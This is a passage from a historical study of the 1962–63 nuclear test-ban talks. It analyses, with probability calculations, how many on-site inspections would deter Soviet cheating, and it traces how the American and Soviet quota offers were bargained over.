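His estimate shows how quickly several uncertain steps can reduce the overall chance. Because the chance of finding proof in the right area was still a guess, the estimate cannot establish how effective the inspections would have been.

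### An illustrative example

Suppose a year's list contains 50 suspicious events, the top of Foster's range, and five of them are secret tests. The other numbers in this example are also assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic clear. The inspecting side cannot tell the tests from the earthquakes, so it picks events to inspect at random.

If N is the number of events, k the number of tests and n the number of inspections, the chance of selecting at least one test is:

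1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every event the inspectors choose is an earthquake. With three inspections, this is 45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48, or 72 percent, which leaves a 28 percent chance that they select at least one test. The chance of selecting at least one test rises to 55 percent with seven inspections and 93 percent with twenty.

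The team still has to find proof. If the search area contains the site half the time, and a team in the right area finds proof half the time, a visit to the right event succeeds one time in four. Three inspections have about a 7 percent chance of producing proof, and seven have about a 16 percent chance. Even with twenty, the chance would be below 50 percent.

Random selection is a pessimistic assumption, because the United States would also have had intelligence from agents, satellites and intercepted communications. If that intelligence ruled out half of the events on the list, as Foster thought it might, and all of those were earthquakes, the inspectors would be choosing from 25 events, five of which were tests.

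| Inspections | Select a test, 50 events | Find proof, 50 events | Select a test, 25 events | Find proof, 25 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 7% | 50% | 14% |
| 7 | 55% | 16% | 84% | 31% |
| 20 | 93% | 41% | over 99% | 67% |

Three inspections from the shorter list would be nearly as effective as seven from the full list. Intelligence about a specific event would help even more. If it indicated that the event was equally likely to be a test or an earthquake, inspecting that event would be about as likely to select a test as six random inspections.

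Intelligence could also mislead the inspectors. If the Soviet Union arranged its tests to look harmless and American analysts struck all five from the list, inspecting the remaining events would find nothing. The inspecting side also could not wait until December to choose the year's most suspicious event. *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18*, a State Department cable of instructions to the American delegation, would require that side to submit its data on an event within 60 days, so it would often have to decide whether to use an inspection before knowing what else would happen that year.

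The length of the list also explains how officials could disagree about the same quota. ACDA claimed that inspections would give "a good probability of detecting at least one of a series of tests." The Joint Chiefs of Staff cited Air Force calculations that inspectors would have little chance of selecting even one. With five tests and seven inspections, the chance of selecting at least one test is 84 percent if the list contains 25 events but 22 percent if it contains 150. Each claim could be correct, given that side's view of which events were suspicious.

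### Proof, deterrence and other standards

Whether a 16 percent chance of proof was enough depended on the purpose of the inspections. It was clearly too low if the purpose was to prove a violation. Under the example's assumptions, no quota the two governments had discussed since 1960 would have been enough without good intelligence. A higher quota would still have helped, but the government would have done better to improve the searches first.

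Most supporters of the treaty wanted instead to deter the Soviet Union from testing, and a government may decide not to cheat even when it would probably get away with it. Suppose that a secret series of tests is worth G to a government, and that it would lose L if exposed. If p is the chance of exposure, cheating is worthwhile on average only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. To deter cheating, the loss has to be about thirteen times the gain if the chance of exposure is 7 percent, and about five times the gain if it is 16 percent.

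Nobody could measure how much being caught cheating would have harmed the Soviet Union, but the harm might have been great. Exposure would have freed the United States to test again and embarrassed the Soviet government in front of the non-aligned countries. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's last secretary of state, had been willing to accept what Burr and Montford call an "imperfect" system because he thought it would discourage cheating. Khrushchev had made much the same argument in 1959. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, however, wanted an ironclad system.

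The Joint Chiefs replied that a deterrent requires "a fair expectation of detecting violations". This is too strict as a general rule, since a small risk of a very large loss can also deter. But the Chiefs were right to ask ACDA for a number. Without one, ACDA officials could call any quota a reasonable deterrent, including the three inspections they were refusing to accept.

Much of ACDA's case rested on its assumption that a useful programme of secret tests would have to be long. In the 50-event example, seven inspections would have a 14 percent chance of selecting a lone secret test, but an 81 percent chance of selecting at least one of ten. On 6 March Kennedy told reporters that he would insist on a treaty under which the United States could detect a series of secret underground tests. At a meeting of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Macovescu pointed out that the Americans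 had used a stricter standard the previous August, when their delegate argued that a single test could provide valuable information and asked how anybody could know what counted as a series if some tests went undetected.

In a paper attached to his notes of the White House meeting, McCone argued that the Soviet Union could spread a series of tests over several locations, learn something useful about weapons and escape detection. This objection is stronger for tests below the detection threshold, because above it each extra test gives the inspectors another chance, wherever it takes place.

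Smith thought the deterrence argument weakened the case for inspections. Some officials had said that undetected Soviet tests could not alter the military balance. If that was true, he wrote, the United States did not need inspections at all, and the Soviet Union was right that the Americans wanted them for political reasons. Smith was not sure it was true. Even if it was, his conclusion does not quite follow, because a few small tests might be harmless while a long series was dangerous. Inspections could then be useful by limiting cheating, even if they rarely caught any particular test.

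The administration also had to satisfy people at home who would judge the quota against earlier American demands. Representative Craig Hosmer, who led the House Republicans' opposition to the talks, wanted to return to terms that included twenty inspections. An official could tell him that seven good inspections might be worth more than twenty poor ones, but would then have to explain how likely a good inspection was to succeed, which the scientists did not know. This audience found a large number reassuring in itself, and a frank estimate of the chance of finding proof could have made even twenty seem inadequate.

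Finally, some officials cared more about getting the Soviet Union to accept foreign inspectors at all than about the tests inspectors might catch. According to Smith, establishing this "principle of inspection" was the main American objective. By that standard the size of the quota hardly mattered, and Khrushchev had already given the Americans much of what they wanted when he again offered two or three inspections in December 1962. But Smith argued that a poor inspection system would set a poor precedent. He said he would prefer a moratorium with no inspections, during which the United States stayed ready to test, to a badly inspected treaty that made the country complacent.

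His worry about complacency was reasonable, but his preference is hard to defend on the numbers alone. A small chance of exposing a violation is better than none, and the United States could have stayed ready to test even under a treaty.

### Was seven technically different from three?

The Soviet government denied that the number of inspections was a technical question. Kuznetsov rejected Dean's argument that it should bear a reasonable scientific relationship to the number of unidentified events. When Dean asked for scientific evidence that national stations could identify nuclear explosions, Kuznetsov answered that this would only prolong the discussion. *Current Status Geneva Test Ban Negotiations*, a background paper from the Eisenhower administration, had already rejected a quota "based on a purely political decision".

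Macovescu defended the Soviet position by arguing that the equal quotas were political. He said that about three times as many seismic events occurred in the United States as in the Soviet Union, yet the Americans were proposing seven inspections for each country. If seven was the scientific number for the Soviet Union, he argued, the United States should accept twenty-one, and if seven was right for the United States, the Soviet Union should accept two or three.

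He was right about the equality, which came from the diplomatic need to treat both countries alike. But this does not show that seven was too many for the Soviet Union. It could equally have been too few for the United States, where the Soviet Union was free to ask for more. The Soviet side had not calculated its own offer from earthquake data either. Macovescu described the two or three inspections as extra insurance that was not really necessary and as a political step to help reach a treaty.

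American experts could not agree on a scientific basis for the number of inspections. Wiesner later wrote that five a year would have provided adequate security, according to Jacobson and Stein. Foster told McCone that six would be acceptable, Barber said six to eight, and the Joint Chiefs still wanted twelve to twenty. The Chiefs counted more events as suspicious, but much of the disagreement was about how large a risk the country should take.

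In the example, increasing the number of inspections from three to seven still roughly doubles the chance of selecting a test and the chance of finding proof. But the improvement is gradual, with no threshold between three and seven at which a useless system becomes reliable. The first inspection adds 10 percentage points to the chance of selecting a test, the fourth adds almost eight and the seventh adds about six.

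The best technical argument for more than three inspections was the need to keep one in reserve. Dean told Kuznetsov that with two or three inspections the United States would really have only one, "as we could never be without any." If the United States used its last inspection in June, the Soviet Union could test for the rest of the year knowing that no team would come. Foster argued similarly in Geneva in February 1963, saying that a country would have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year.

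If a country saved two inspections, it would have one available for most of the year under a quota of three, and five under a quota of seven. In the example, one random inspection has a 10 percent chance of selecting a test and five have a 42 percent chance, so the gap between the quotas is wider than the numbers three and seven suggest. The country could still use the saved inspections on events late in the year, but not on a suspicious event in the spring. A country with only three would also hesitate longer before using each one.

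This argument supports a quota larger than three, but it doesn't show that seven inspections were necessary. With two set aside, a quota of five would have left three to use, and a quota of six would have left four.

More effective inspections could also have made up for having fewer of them. In the example, a visit to the right site finds proof one time in four. If that rate rose to a little under six in ten, three inspections would be as likely to expose a violation as the original seven. Barber's preference for a few good inspections therefore had some mathematical support, although he had no evidence that teams could achieve such a success rate.

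Wiesner saw a practical problem with concentrating on the number of inspections. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, he warned that the United States had no clear position on many other terms that would determine the treaty's effectiveness. It had not settled how to select events, how large an area a team could search, who would be on the team or how long each stage could take. The instructions of 18 February filled in many of these details and made the American offer of seven inspections conditional on Soviet acceptance of the procedures.

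## Agreeing on what an inspection would consist of

On 8 March 1963 Rusk told reporters that the Geneva talks had produced no satisfactory answer to the question "the number of what?" Five days later Charles Stelle gave the American answer by describing how each of the seven proposed inspections would work, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963). With so few inspections, each one had to do more to deter cheating. The Americans had already put the terms to Soviet representatives in private and received no reply.

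The terms had to give inspectors enough freedom to find a secret test without giving them unrestricted access to Soviet territory. Almost every detail involved a trade-off between those two aims.

### The right to demand a visit

The American terms would have required the Soviet government to admit a team whenever the other side asked for one, until the year's quota ran out. Kuznetsov had suggested something weaker in 1962. Dean recalled that Kuznetsov asked him in October about two or three "invitational" inspections, and in November read him a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same numbers. The wording was so hedged that Dean could not tell whether a team would have an unquestioned right to enter.

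An inspection by invitation would have been nearly useless for catching a violation. A government that had tested in secret would not invite inspectors to the site. An innocent government might also refuse, to keep foreigners away from a military base, so a refusal would prove little. Refusing an obligatory inspection would itself break the treaty.

The two sides had quarrelled over a similar point earlier in 1962, after the eight non-aligned countries proposed a compromise. When Dean and Godber asked what the proposal meant for inspections, a Soviet delegate accused them of trying to revive the old Western position, according to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. By April 1963 Tsarapkin was speaking simply of two or three inspections a year, and Western leaders took this as acceptance of the principle. But the two governments had still not agreed on a text making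 inspections obligatory.

The negotiators also had to settle who would choose which seismic events to inspect. In January 1963 the Americans still wanted an international official to certify that an event was eligible before the other side could pick it. By February they had dropped this requirement. Under the new proposal, the United States and Britain would submit readings from at least four seismic stations, enough to locate the event, and state that the treaty's criteria did not identify it as natural. After hearing any Soviet explanation, they could choose to inspect it.

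As the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted, this removed an official who might have blocked an inspection, but it also removed the obvious person to settle disputes about the evidence. Wiesner had asked on 12 February whether the international commission would review the seismic data. Stelle said that the data had to meet agreed criteria, but did not say who would decide if the Soviet Union claimed that they didn't. A government with something to hide could have used that gap to dispute the location of every event.

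The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the right to demand inspections on the basis of secret intelligence alone. This might have exposed a test too small or too well muffled for the network to locate, but it would also have let the Americans send a team almost anywhere. The Soviet Union could hardly have distinguished such a request from an attempt to look at a missile base.

The four-station rule limited inspectors to places where the ground had shaken. American officials could still privately use secret intelligence to choose among them. This seems a sensible compromise, although it ruled out inspecting the smallest tests.

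### The search area

A team could search only the area around the event's estimated location, and that estimate might be wrong by many kilometres. In 1961 the Americans had proposed areas of 200 or 500 square kilometres, but they then expected 19 internationally staffed stations in the Soviet Union. With fewer stations close to an event, seismologists would locate it less accurately. In January 1963 Foster's delegation therefore told the Soviet side that a team would probably need 700 to 800 square kilometres, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

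A month later ACDA proposed 300 square kilometres where seismologists had good data on how fast waves travelled through the region, and 500 elsewhere. The Air Force's estimate of a two-thirds chance for 700 square kilometres allows a rough comparison of these areas. Suppose that location errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction. If A is the search area in square kilometres, the Air Force estimate implies that the chance of including the site is:

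1 − (1/3)^(A/700)

| Search area in square kilometres | Chance that it contains the site |
|---|---|
| 200 | 27% |
| 300 | 38% |
| 500 | 54% |
| 700 | 67% |
| 1,470 | 90% |

On this assumption, the Joint Chiefs were right that an area of 300 square kilometres would miss most test sites, and slightly too pessimistic about an area of 500. ACDA could answer that it wanted the smaller area only where locations were more accurate, but the Air Force estimate already assumed well-distributed stations.

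In its final offer, the United States proposed an elliptical inspection area of up to 500 square kilometres, reaching no more than 15 kilometres from its centre. Stelle attributed the reduction from 700 or 800 square kilometres to a careful scientific review. The Air Force study was only a week old when Washington approved the smaller area, so the reduction was probably a concession as well. The Soviet Union had proposed 200 square kilometres in 1960, but in 1963 it did not respond to the American figure.

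The size of the search area also affected how many inspections the Americans needed. If each team went to the location of a real test, three searches of 1,470 square kilometres would include the test site about as often as seven searches of 300 square kilometres. Even when the site was inside the larger area, a team would be less likely to find proof because it had more ground to cover. Still, a government could not judge a quota without knowing how large an area inspectors could search.

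Seven inspections of 500 square kilometres each would have opened 3,500 square kilometres a year to foreigners, less than 0.02 percent of the Soviet Union. How much they saw of the country would have depended much less on the size of these areas than on what lay inside them and what inspectors could observe on the way.

### Time limits

The State Department's instructions of 18 February set a limit for each stage of an inspection in the Soviet Union:

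| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The United States and Britain submit seismic data | 60 days after the event |
| The Soviet Union supplies further information | 7 days |
| The United States and Britain decide whether to inspect | 7 days |
| The Soviet Union announces arrangements for the team | 5 days |
| The team searches from the ground and the air | 6 weeks |
| The team drills, if necessary | 3 to 6 months (still under consideration) |
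| The team reports | 30 days after finishing |

If each party used all the time allowed, 79 days would pass between the event and the Soviet reply about arrangements. A violator could use that time to remove equipment and clean up the site. The Americans could shorten the delay by submitting their data early, but then they would have less time to compare the event with others before using up an inspection.

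The Joint Chiefs wanted teams to be able to stay for as long as six months. The American terms set a six-week limit, but drilling could extend the stay by several months, which brought the terms closer to what the Chiefs wanted. The team had to give notice of drilling within five weeks, and the equipment had to arrive by the end of the sixth. If bad roads or an unhelpful host delayed the rig, the team might never reach the debris underground.

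A long stay also gave inspectors more time to observe things unrelated to testing. Limiting them to the search area reduced that problem. A requirement to name a drilling site would have reduced it further, but the Americans did not propose that in these instructions. The Soviet government named no time limit of its own.

### Inspectors and their transport

In January the Americans suggested that half of each team in the Soviet Union be American or British and half come from countries outside both alliances. They would also still accept the formula in their August 1962 draft, under which an international official picked the team. In February they asked for a team of 20, led by an American or Briton, with 14 American and British technical experts and six people from non-aligned countries. Stelle said the technical work required about 14 specialists, so a team of 28 would again be evenly split.

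American and British experts knew what a nuclear test site looked like and had a strong reason to search hard for one. Washington would also be more likely to believe them if they found nothing. But raising their share of the team from 50 to 70 percent made it look more like the group of "NATO spies" that the Soviet government had complained about. Soviet observers could accompany the team in equal numbers, so a team of 20 inspectors could have had 20 observers.

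The inspection team would bring its own instruments, and the Soviet Union would take the team to its base and provide trucks and helicopters. The Joint Chiefs objected that inspectors should provide everything themselves. A host that controlled the helicopters could use breakdowns and delays to waste much of a six-week search. But foreign aircraft could photograph everything along their route across the country. Soviet transport was a reasonable safeguard against this if the treaty also gave the team extra time to make up for delays, but the instructions allowed a late start only by mutual agreement.

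Inspectors would be free to move around the search area, fly low over it and dig. Wiesner had asked whether the team or the host would supply aerial photographs. Stelle did not mention photographs, which left open a question that was important to a government worried about spying.

### Spying and closed defence sites

Tsarapkin made the charge of spying most directly on 8 April. He said that the United States wanted more inspections to satisfy its intelligence services, since each extra visit was another chance to collect information (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting*, 1963). Godber replied that if the Soviet Union could safely accept three inspections, he did not see how seven could completely undermine its security.

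Seven inspections would have offered more opportunities to spy than three, though Godber was right that no obvious danger began at the fourth. A government that thought each visit harmful could consistently accept a few in return for a treaty and refuse more. The better answer to Tsarapkin was to make each visit less revealing.

The Americans offered to let the host country bar inspectors from sensitive defence installations within the search area. The Joint Chiefs warned that a large closed area would amount to a veto, because the host could set off a test explosion inside it. They could accept very small exclusions if inspectors could get close enough to tell whether a nuclear test had taken place.

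The private instructions of 18 February met most of this objection by limiting the exclusion to a building, but in public Stelle spoke of an "installation", which could cover a whole base. The host would have to explain in a report why it was closing the site, and abuse of the rule would be grounds for leaving the treaty. The other side could then inspect the rest of the area or cancel without losing an inspection from its quota, so the host could not exhaust the quota by announcing closures. But if the inspectors went elsewhere, the suspicious event would remain unexplained.

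Reciprocity was another safeguard. The Joint Chiefs observed that a country might not abuse its access because the other could retaliate in kind during its own inspections. This deterrent would have worked best if both sides expected to keep using the treaty.

Dean had suggested a more ambitious arrangement to Kuznetsov in November 1962. Because most Soviet earthquakes occurred in a few regions, the two countries' scientists could divide the Soviet Union into seismic and non-seismic areas and distribute stations and inspections among those areas. This could have kept most foreigners away from the interior. It also made sense for detection, since an unexplained tremor would stand out in an area with few earthquakes. Kuznetsov showed no interest because his government would accept only two or three stations in the whole country.

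### Black boxes

Black boxes could collect data inside the Soviet Union with fewer foreigners living there. Two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, had promoted the idea at a meeting of Pugwash, which brought together scientists from East and West. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called their suggestions worth intensive development but said his scientists wanted many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned. Dean was sceptical, partly because no trained American seismologist had attended the meeting.

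Each station would have instruments to record short and long seismic waves in three directions. The Americans would provide sealed recorders and some sealed instruments for the stations on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would help maintain them. All three governments would agree on the design, which would give the host some protection against hidden spying equipment.

Foreign staff could collect the sealed recordings up to eight times a year. Between their visits, Soviet staff would send copies from an identical recorder outside the station, perhaps once a week. If anyone altered a copy, comparing it with the sealed recording would reveal the change. Eight evenly spaced collections would be about 46 days apart, so the Americans would normally have a trustworthy recording within the 60 days they had to submit data on an event.

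Analysts could use the stations' data to check what Soviet-run stations reported and to learn how seismic waves travelled through Soviet territory. Knowing this would help them locate events more accurately and leave fewer unidentified. Wiesner told Kennedy that a well-designed network could lower the number of inspections needed for a given level of surveillance but could not replace inspections.

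The best site for a station depended on its purpose. A station near frequent earthquakes would record them at close range, while a quiet site made faint signals easier to detect. The Americans mainly wanted the boxes in the United States to verify existing stations, so they suggested putting most of them beside those stations. Tsarapkin proposed three American sites: the Augusta–Columbia area of South Carolina, the Santa Fe–Albuquerque area of New Mexico and an area around Spokane in Washington state. He said Soviet scientists had chosen them with the earthquake zones in mind. The first two areas were also close to major nuclear weapons facilities, at Savannah River and Los Alamos, so the Americans had reason to think about espionage too.

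The two governments made some progress on where to put the stations. According to the American Presidency Project, Khrushchev agreed in a letter of 7 January to move two of the proposed Soviet stations at Kennedy's request. According to the Office of the Historian, Foster suggested other Soviet sites later that month, and the two sides exchanged measurements of background noise.

The two sides still disagreed about how many black boxes to install. Dean had asked Kuznetsov for nearly ten stations in the Soviet Union, but he meant staffed stations under international supervision. In January 1963 Foster used ten black boxes as an example for the United States, but warned that this did not imply any particular number for the Soviet Union. The February offer was seven in each country. The Soviet side held to three, and Macovescu pointed out that three more would stand just outside the Soviet frontiers.

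The disagreement over black boxes mattered less than the one over inspections. The State Department's record of a White House meeting on 18 February includes McCone's notes on black boxes, in which he wrote "0" beside both Wiesner and the Atomic Energy Commission. The note is too short to interpret with confidence, but they may have thought that the treaty did not need any. Seven stations with eight collections each would have required up to 56 foreign visits a year, many more than the number of inspections. The Soviet government could have controlled those visits more easily, because the collectors would go to the same few places every time.

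### Settling the number or the terms first

The two governments also disagreed about the order of discussion. The Soviet Union wanted to settle the number of inspections and black boxes first. Kurka, the Czechoslovak delegate, argued in Geneva on 8 April that discussing procedures without an agreed quota would be academic and create the illusion of serious negotiations. Tsarapkin accused the West of leading the talks into a "morass" of technical details.

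Stelle answered that the West was willing to discuss the number of inspections and their terms in parallel. It wanted agreement on the main principles and would leave the details to the treaty's drafters. Kennedy and Macmillan took a firmer line in their joint letter to Khrushchev of 15 April, writing that the two sides were unlikely to agree on a final number until they had settled most of the other matters (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

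Settling either the number of inspections or the procedures first carried a risk. If the Americans accepted three inspections first, the Soviet Union could then insist on a small search area, a short stay and large closed zones. Foster had warned in January that agreeing on a quota would be futile if other procedures could block the inspections. If the Soviet Union accepted the American procedures first, it would reveal how much access it could tolerate before it knew how many inspections it would have to allow, and the Americans could keep asking for seven.

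The Americans had the better argument, because the terms of an inspection largely determined how useful it would be. The Soviet position was also inconsistent. Soviet negotiators had discussed the sites and noise levels of black boxes without first agreeing on how many to build, so they could have discussed the search area in the same way. And if the remaining terms were as easy to settle as Khrushchev maintained, the Soviets would have lost little by giving an opinion on them.

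But the Americans had made this argument harder for the Soviets to trust. On 16 January Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, asked Foster exactly how the black boxes would affect the inspection quota. Foster doubted there was an exact relationship and said that political judgments came into it. Tsarapkin then asked what changes in the other terms would persuade the United States to accept fewer inspections. Foster did not offer a trade and told him it was time for the Soviet Union to respond.

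Foster could not easily have made a precise offer that day, because Washington was still undecided about its own terms. Wiesner feared that this indecision would make Washington look unserious about a treaty. Within weeks, the American positions changed to include a smaller search area, which favoured the Soviet Union, and a larger share of American and British inspectors, which did not. Senator Humphrey, who supported a treaty, told the Senate in March that Kuznetsov had accused the Americans of toughening their position and was "a good deal more correct" than some of their critics at home.

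Negotiating the number of inspections and their terms as a package could have avoided the problem of which to settle first. Each side could have offered a number on condition that the other accepted particular terms. The American proposal of seven inspections already took this form. The Soviet delegation could have answered with three inspections and its own terms for the search area, team and time limits, but it refused to discuss such terms. The Americans did not say which improvements in the terms would persuade them to accept fewer inspections.

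In their April letter, Kennedy and Macmillan called the situation an "impasse". They thought neither side would move under the existing method of negotiation, because each feared giving up a point of substance without getting a treaty in return.

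## Bargaining over the number, autumn 1962 to spring 1963

The impasse that Kennedy and Macmillan described in April 1963 had developed over about six months. In that time the American demand fell from between twelve and twenty inspections a year to seven, while the Soviet offer rose from none to two or three and went no higher. The negotiators exchanged many of these figures in private, and American officials discussed some only among themselves.

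| Date | Who gave the figure | Inspections a year | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 1962 | Kuznetsov, to Dean | 2 or 3, by invitation | Private |
| November 1962 | Kuznetsov, reading a memorandum from Khrushchev | At most 2 or 3 | Private |
| November 1962 | Dean, to Kuznetsov | 8 to 10 | Private |
| 19 December 1962 | Khrushchev, to Kennedy | 2 or 3 | Private, published later |
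| 28 December 1962 | Kennedy, to Khrushchev | 8 to 10 | Private until 20 January |
| 7 January 1963 | Khrushchev, to Kennedy | 2 or 3 | Private, published later |
| 20 January 1963 | Dean, to Tsarapkin | At least 8 to 10 | Private |
| 6 February 1963 | Foster, to McCone | 10 as policy, 6 in his own view | Inside the US government |
| 18 February 1963 | McNamara, at the White House | 6, or 8 to 10 | Inside the US government |
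| February 1963 | The United States, at Geneva | 7 | Public |
| 15 April 1963 | Kennedy and Macmillan, to Khrushchev | A quota over several years, with no figure | Private |
| 25 April 1963 | Unnamed sources, to Reuters | 30 over seven years | Public, unconfirmed |

### Dean and Kuznetsov in New York

The "two or three" that Khrushchev wrote of in September 1962 were black boxes. In a letter to Kennedy on 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) argued that the governments could move quickly because the scientists already seemed to agree. He preferred a ban on all tests. If the West was not ready for one, he would accept a partial treaty with a five-year moratorium on underground explosions. Kennedy replied that the two governments could agree on how many inspections to allow, but he did not suggest a figure.

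American diplomats deliberately avoided numbers. Dean was following State Department instructions, and he saw no point in discussing a figure until the Soviet Union accepted obligatory inspections in principle. This made some sense, since the Soviets would have started bargaining from any figure the Americans named early. But it left Soviet leaders to guess how many inspections they would be agreeing to. They knew of the old demand for twelve to twenty and had heard Godber's "double handful at most".

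Dean described two conversations with Kuznetsov in New York. In the first, a short one in late October, Kuznetsov asked whether the United States could accept two or three stations and two or three inspections by invitation. Dean said he replied "emphatically no", but added that the Soviet side would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted obligatory inspections and international supervision of the stations.

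On 7 November, the day after the American congressional elections, Kuznetsov asked for another meeting. Dean brought Alex Akalovsky of the State Department, and Kuznetsov brought a colleague named Timerbaev. Kuznetsov read out Khrushchev's memorandum with its limit of two or three, and Dean called it unacceptable. Kuznetsov then reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of stations and inspections.

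Dean decided to explain what he meant by "small", although the Soviet Union had still not accepted the principle. He said the American figure could come down from twelve, but to a number closer to eight to ten than to two or three. Kuznetsov answered that his government would never agree to anything like that. When Dean again refused two or three, Kuznetsov said, "then there can be no agreement."

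If Dean's account is right, each man left the meeting knowing the number of inspections the other had named. Six weeks later, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy as though the Americans had named a much lower number.

### The letters between Khrushchev and Kennedy

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and a prominent campaigner against nuclear tests, visited Moscow in December on an errand for Pope John XXIII. Before he left, Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way to achieve them. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev told Cousins during a conversation of more than three hours that he wanted to meet Kennedy "more than halfway". Five days later, on 19 December, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter offering two or three inspections a year and three black boxes.

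Kennedy replied on 28 December in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. He welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections in principle and promised to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. But he rejected most of the details. Khrushchev had implied that inspectors should visit only earthquake regions, and Kennedy pointed out that a tremor anywhere else would be especially suspicious. He also thought the three proposed stations were in the wrong places, since all lay outside the regions with the most earthquakes.

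Kennedy wrote that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding" about the number of inspections. Khrushchev apparently believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that the United States might accept between two and four. Dean had assured Kennedy that the only figure he mentioned was between eight and ten.

The letter also corrected a similar mistake about the black boxes. Khrushchev had described them as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy had understood them to be a Soviet proposal that some American scientists had discussed at the Pugwash meeting in London. He wrote that those scientists had spoken only for themselves, not for the government. Khrushchev had therefore already mistaken informal talks for an official American position once, which makes it easier to believe that he did the same with the number of inspections.

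Kennedy and Khrushchev also disagreed about who had made the last concession. Kennedy wrote that the United States had come down substantially, from between twelve and twenty inspections to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped for an "equivalent motion" from the Soviet side. He treated two or three inspections as an old offer, and the Soviet Union had indeed proposed three in 1960. But it had withdrawn that offer in November 1961, and Khrushchev regarded any inspections as a new concession. On 7 January he replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he had agreed to it "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences". He called this a serious step in Kennedy's direction.

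It would have helped if Kennedy had said what Soviet move he would regard as equivalent to the American one. The middle of the American range had fallen from sixteen inspections to nine. A proportional change in the Soviet offer would have raised it to between four and five. Kennedy instead asked for movement in general, which Khrushchev thought he had just provided.

### Ten meetings in January

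Khrushchev agreed to send Fedorenko and Tsarapkin to meet Foster. According to the Office of the Historian, they met ten times between 14 and 31 January, six times in New York and four times in Washington. Macmillan had asked on 13 January for Britain to take part, and Kennedy agreed the same day, but the Soviet side formally accepted British participation only after the fourth meeting.

The talks produced some useful information, including a Soviet list of 73 permanent seismic stations, but did not bring the two sides closer on inspections. On 18 January, after only four meetings, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that he was disappointed with the American approach. His disappointment is understandable if the Soviet leaders thought they had already met the American demand, because they expected Foster to accept their offer and he was asking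 about procedures and station sites.

Two days later Kennedy's letter of 28 December became public. In it, the president had asked for eight to ten inspections and written that Khrushchev had misunderstood Dean. Publication probably made compromise more difficult, because critics at home could compare any new figure with the one in the letter. On the same day, Dean repeated to Tsarapkin that eight to ten was the minimum.

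Fedorenko ended the private talks on 31 January and said his government would continue negotiating in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which was due to meet again on 12 February. An American briefing note of 1 February called this a tactical move. According to the note, the Soviet Union still wanted a treaty and hoped that other countries at Geneva would press the United States to ask for less verification.

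That was a reasonable reading, and it could be true even if Khrushchev felt cheated. A government that thought it had already made the agreed concession would also have wanted publicity. Whatever the motive, the Soviet side had little reason to regret the move, because within three weeks Washington had reduced its demand again without any new Soviet concession.

### From ten to seven

When Foster met McCone on 6 February, American policy still called for ten inspections a year. McCone's record of the conversation, which the Office of the Historian published, shows that Foster personally thought six would be acceptable. Foster also said he had indicated to Kuznetsov a willingness to compromise on ten. He had no sign that the Soviet Union would raise its own offer.

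McCone wrote this down two days after the conversation, and he may have confused the names, since Foster's Soviet counterparts in January were Fedorenko and Tsarapkin. But if Foster did give the hint, it was a poor bargaining move, because it told the Soviet side that ten was not the real minimum without asking for anything in exchange. It would also show that American officials gave informal signals about the number while their government was trying to correct the effects of an earlier signal. Still, hinting at a number below ten was very different from offering three.

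Kennedy and his senior advisers discussed the American position at the White House on 18 February. According to the State Department's record, McNamara thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, warned that the Soviet Union would never go above five. Rusk did not want to open up the question of numbers.

The instructions the government sent to Geneva the same day specified seven inspections, though McCone's notes of the meeting do not record how it arrived at that figure. Seven was one more than Foster thought necessary and two more than Thompson thought obtainable. The Americans had already made several opening bids: about twenty inspections in 1960, twelve to twenty in 1961 and eight to ten in November 1962. Each time they had described the figure as what security required. After that, seven made less sense as another opening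 bid intended to produce five or six.

By February 1963 a Soviet negotiator could reasonably have expected the Americans to lower their figure again without a Soviet concession, because they had made their previous reductions without a Soviet increase. The Americans learned to expect no movement from the Soviet government, which returned to two or three inspections whatever they proposed. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records the same response to the offer of seven.

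Khrushchev had gone directly from offering no inspections to offering what he seems to have regarded as his final number, so he had nothing left to concede when Kennedy refused it. If he had offered one inspection in December and three in February, the Americans might have seen the movement they were asking for, even though the final offer would have been the same.

### Whether an American had suggested two or three

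The dispute over Dean's remarks became public in February, when Kuznetsov told a plenary meeting in Geneva that Dean had said in New York that the United States would accept three automatic stations and three inspections. Foster telephoned Dean on the morning of 23 February. Dean wrote a denial the same day and asked Foster to place it in the conference record. He insisted that he had "never at any time" agreed to or suggested three stations or three inspections. The State Department's document list *March 1963* includes a 1 March telegram from Geneva containing part of a statement by Foster on the Dean–Kuznetsov conversations.

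There are good reasons to believe Dean. American policy at the time required far more than three inspections, and he had given Kennedy the same figure of eight to ten by 28 December, long before Kuznetsov's speech. He also named a witness from the State Department who was at the November meeting and could have contradicted him.

His letter is weaker evidence about October. He named no witness to that conversation, and he was describing it almost four months later, after a Soviet minister had publicly accused him of making an offer and withdrawing it. According to the letter, his November report to Washington said that he had urged Kuznetsov to accept nearer eight to ten *stations*, but the letter does not say that the report gave a figure for inspections. He may have left the inspections out when he summarised the report, but his summary does not confirm the disputed figure.

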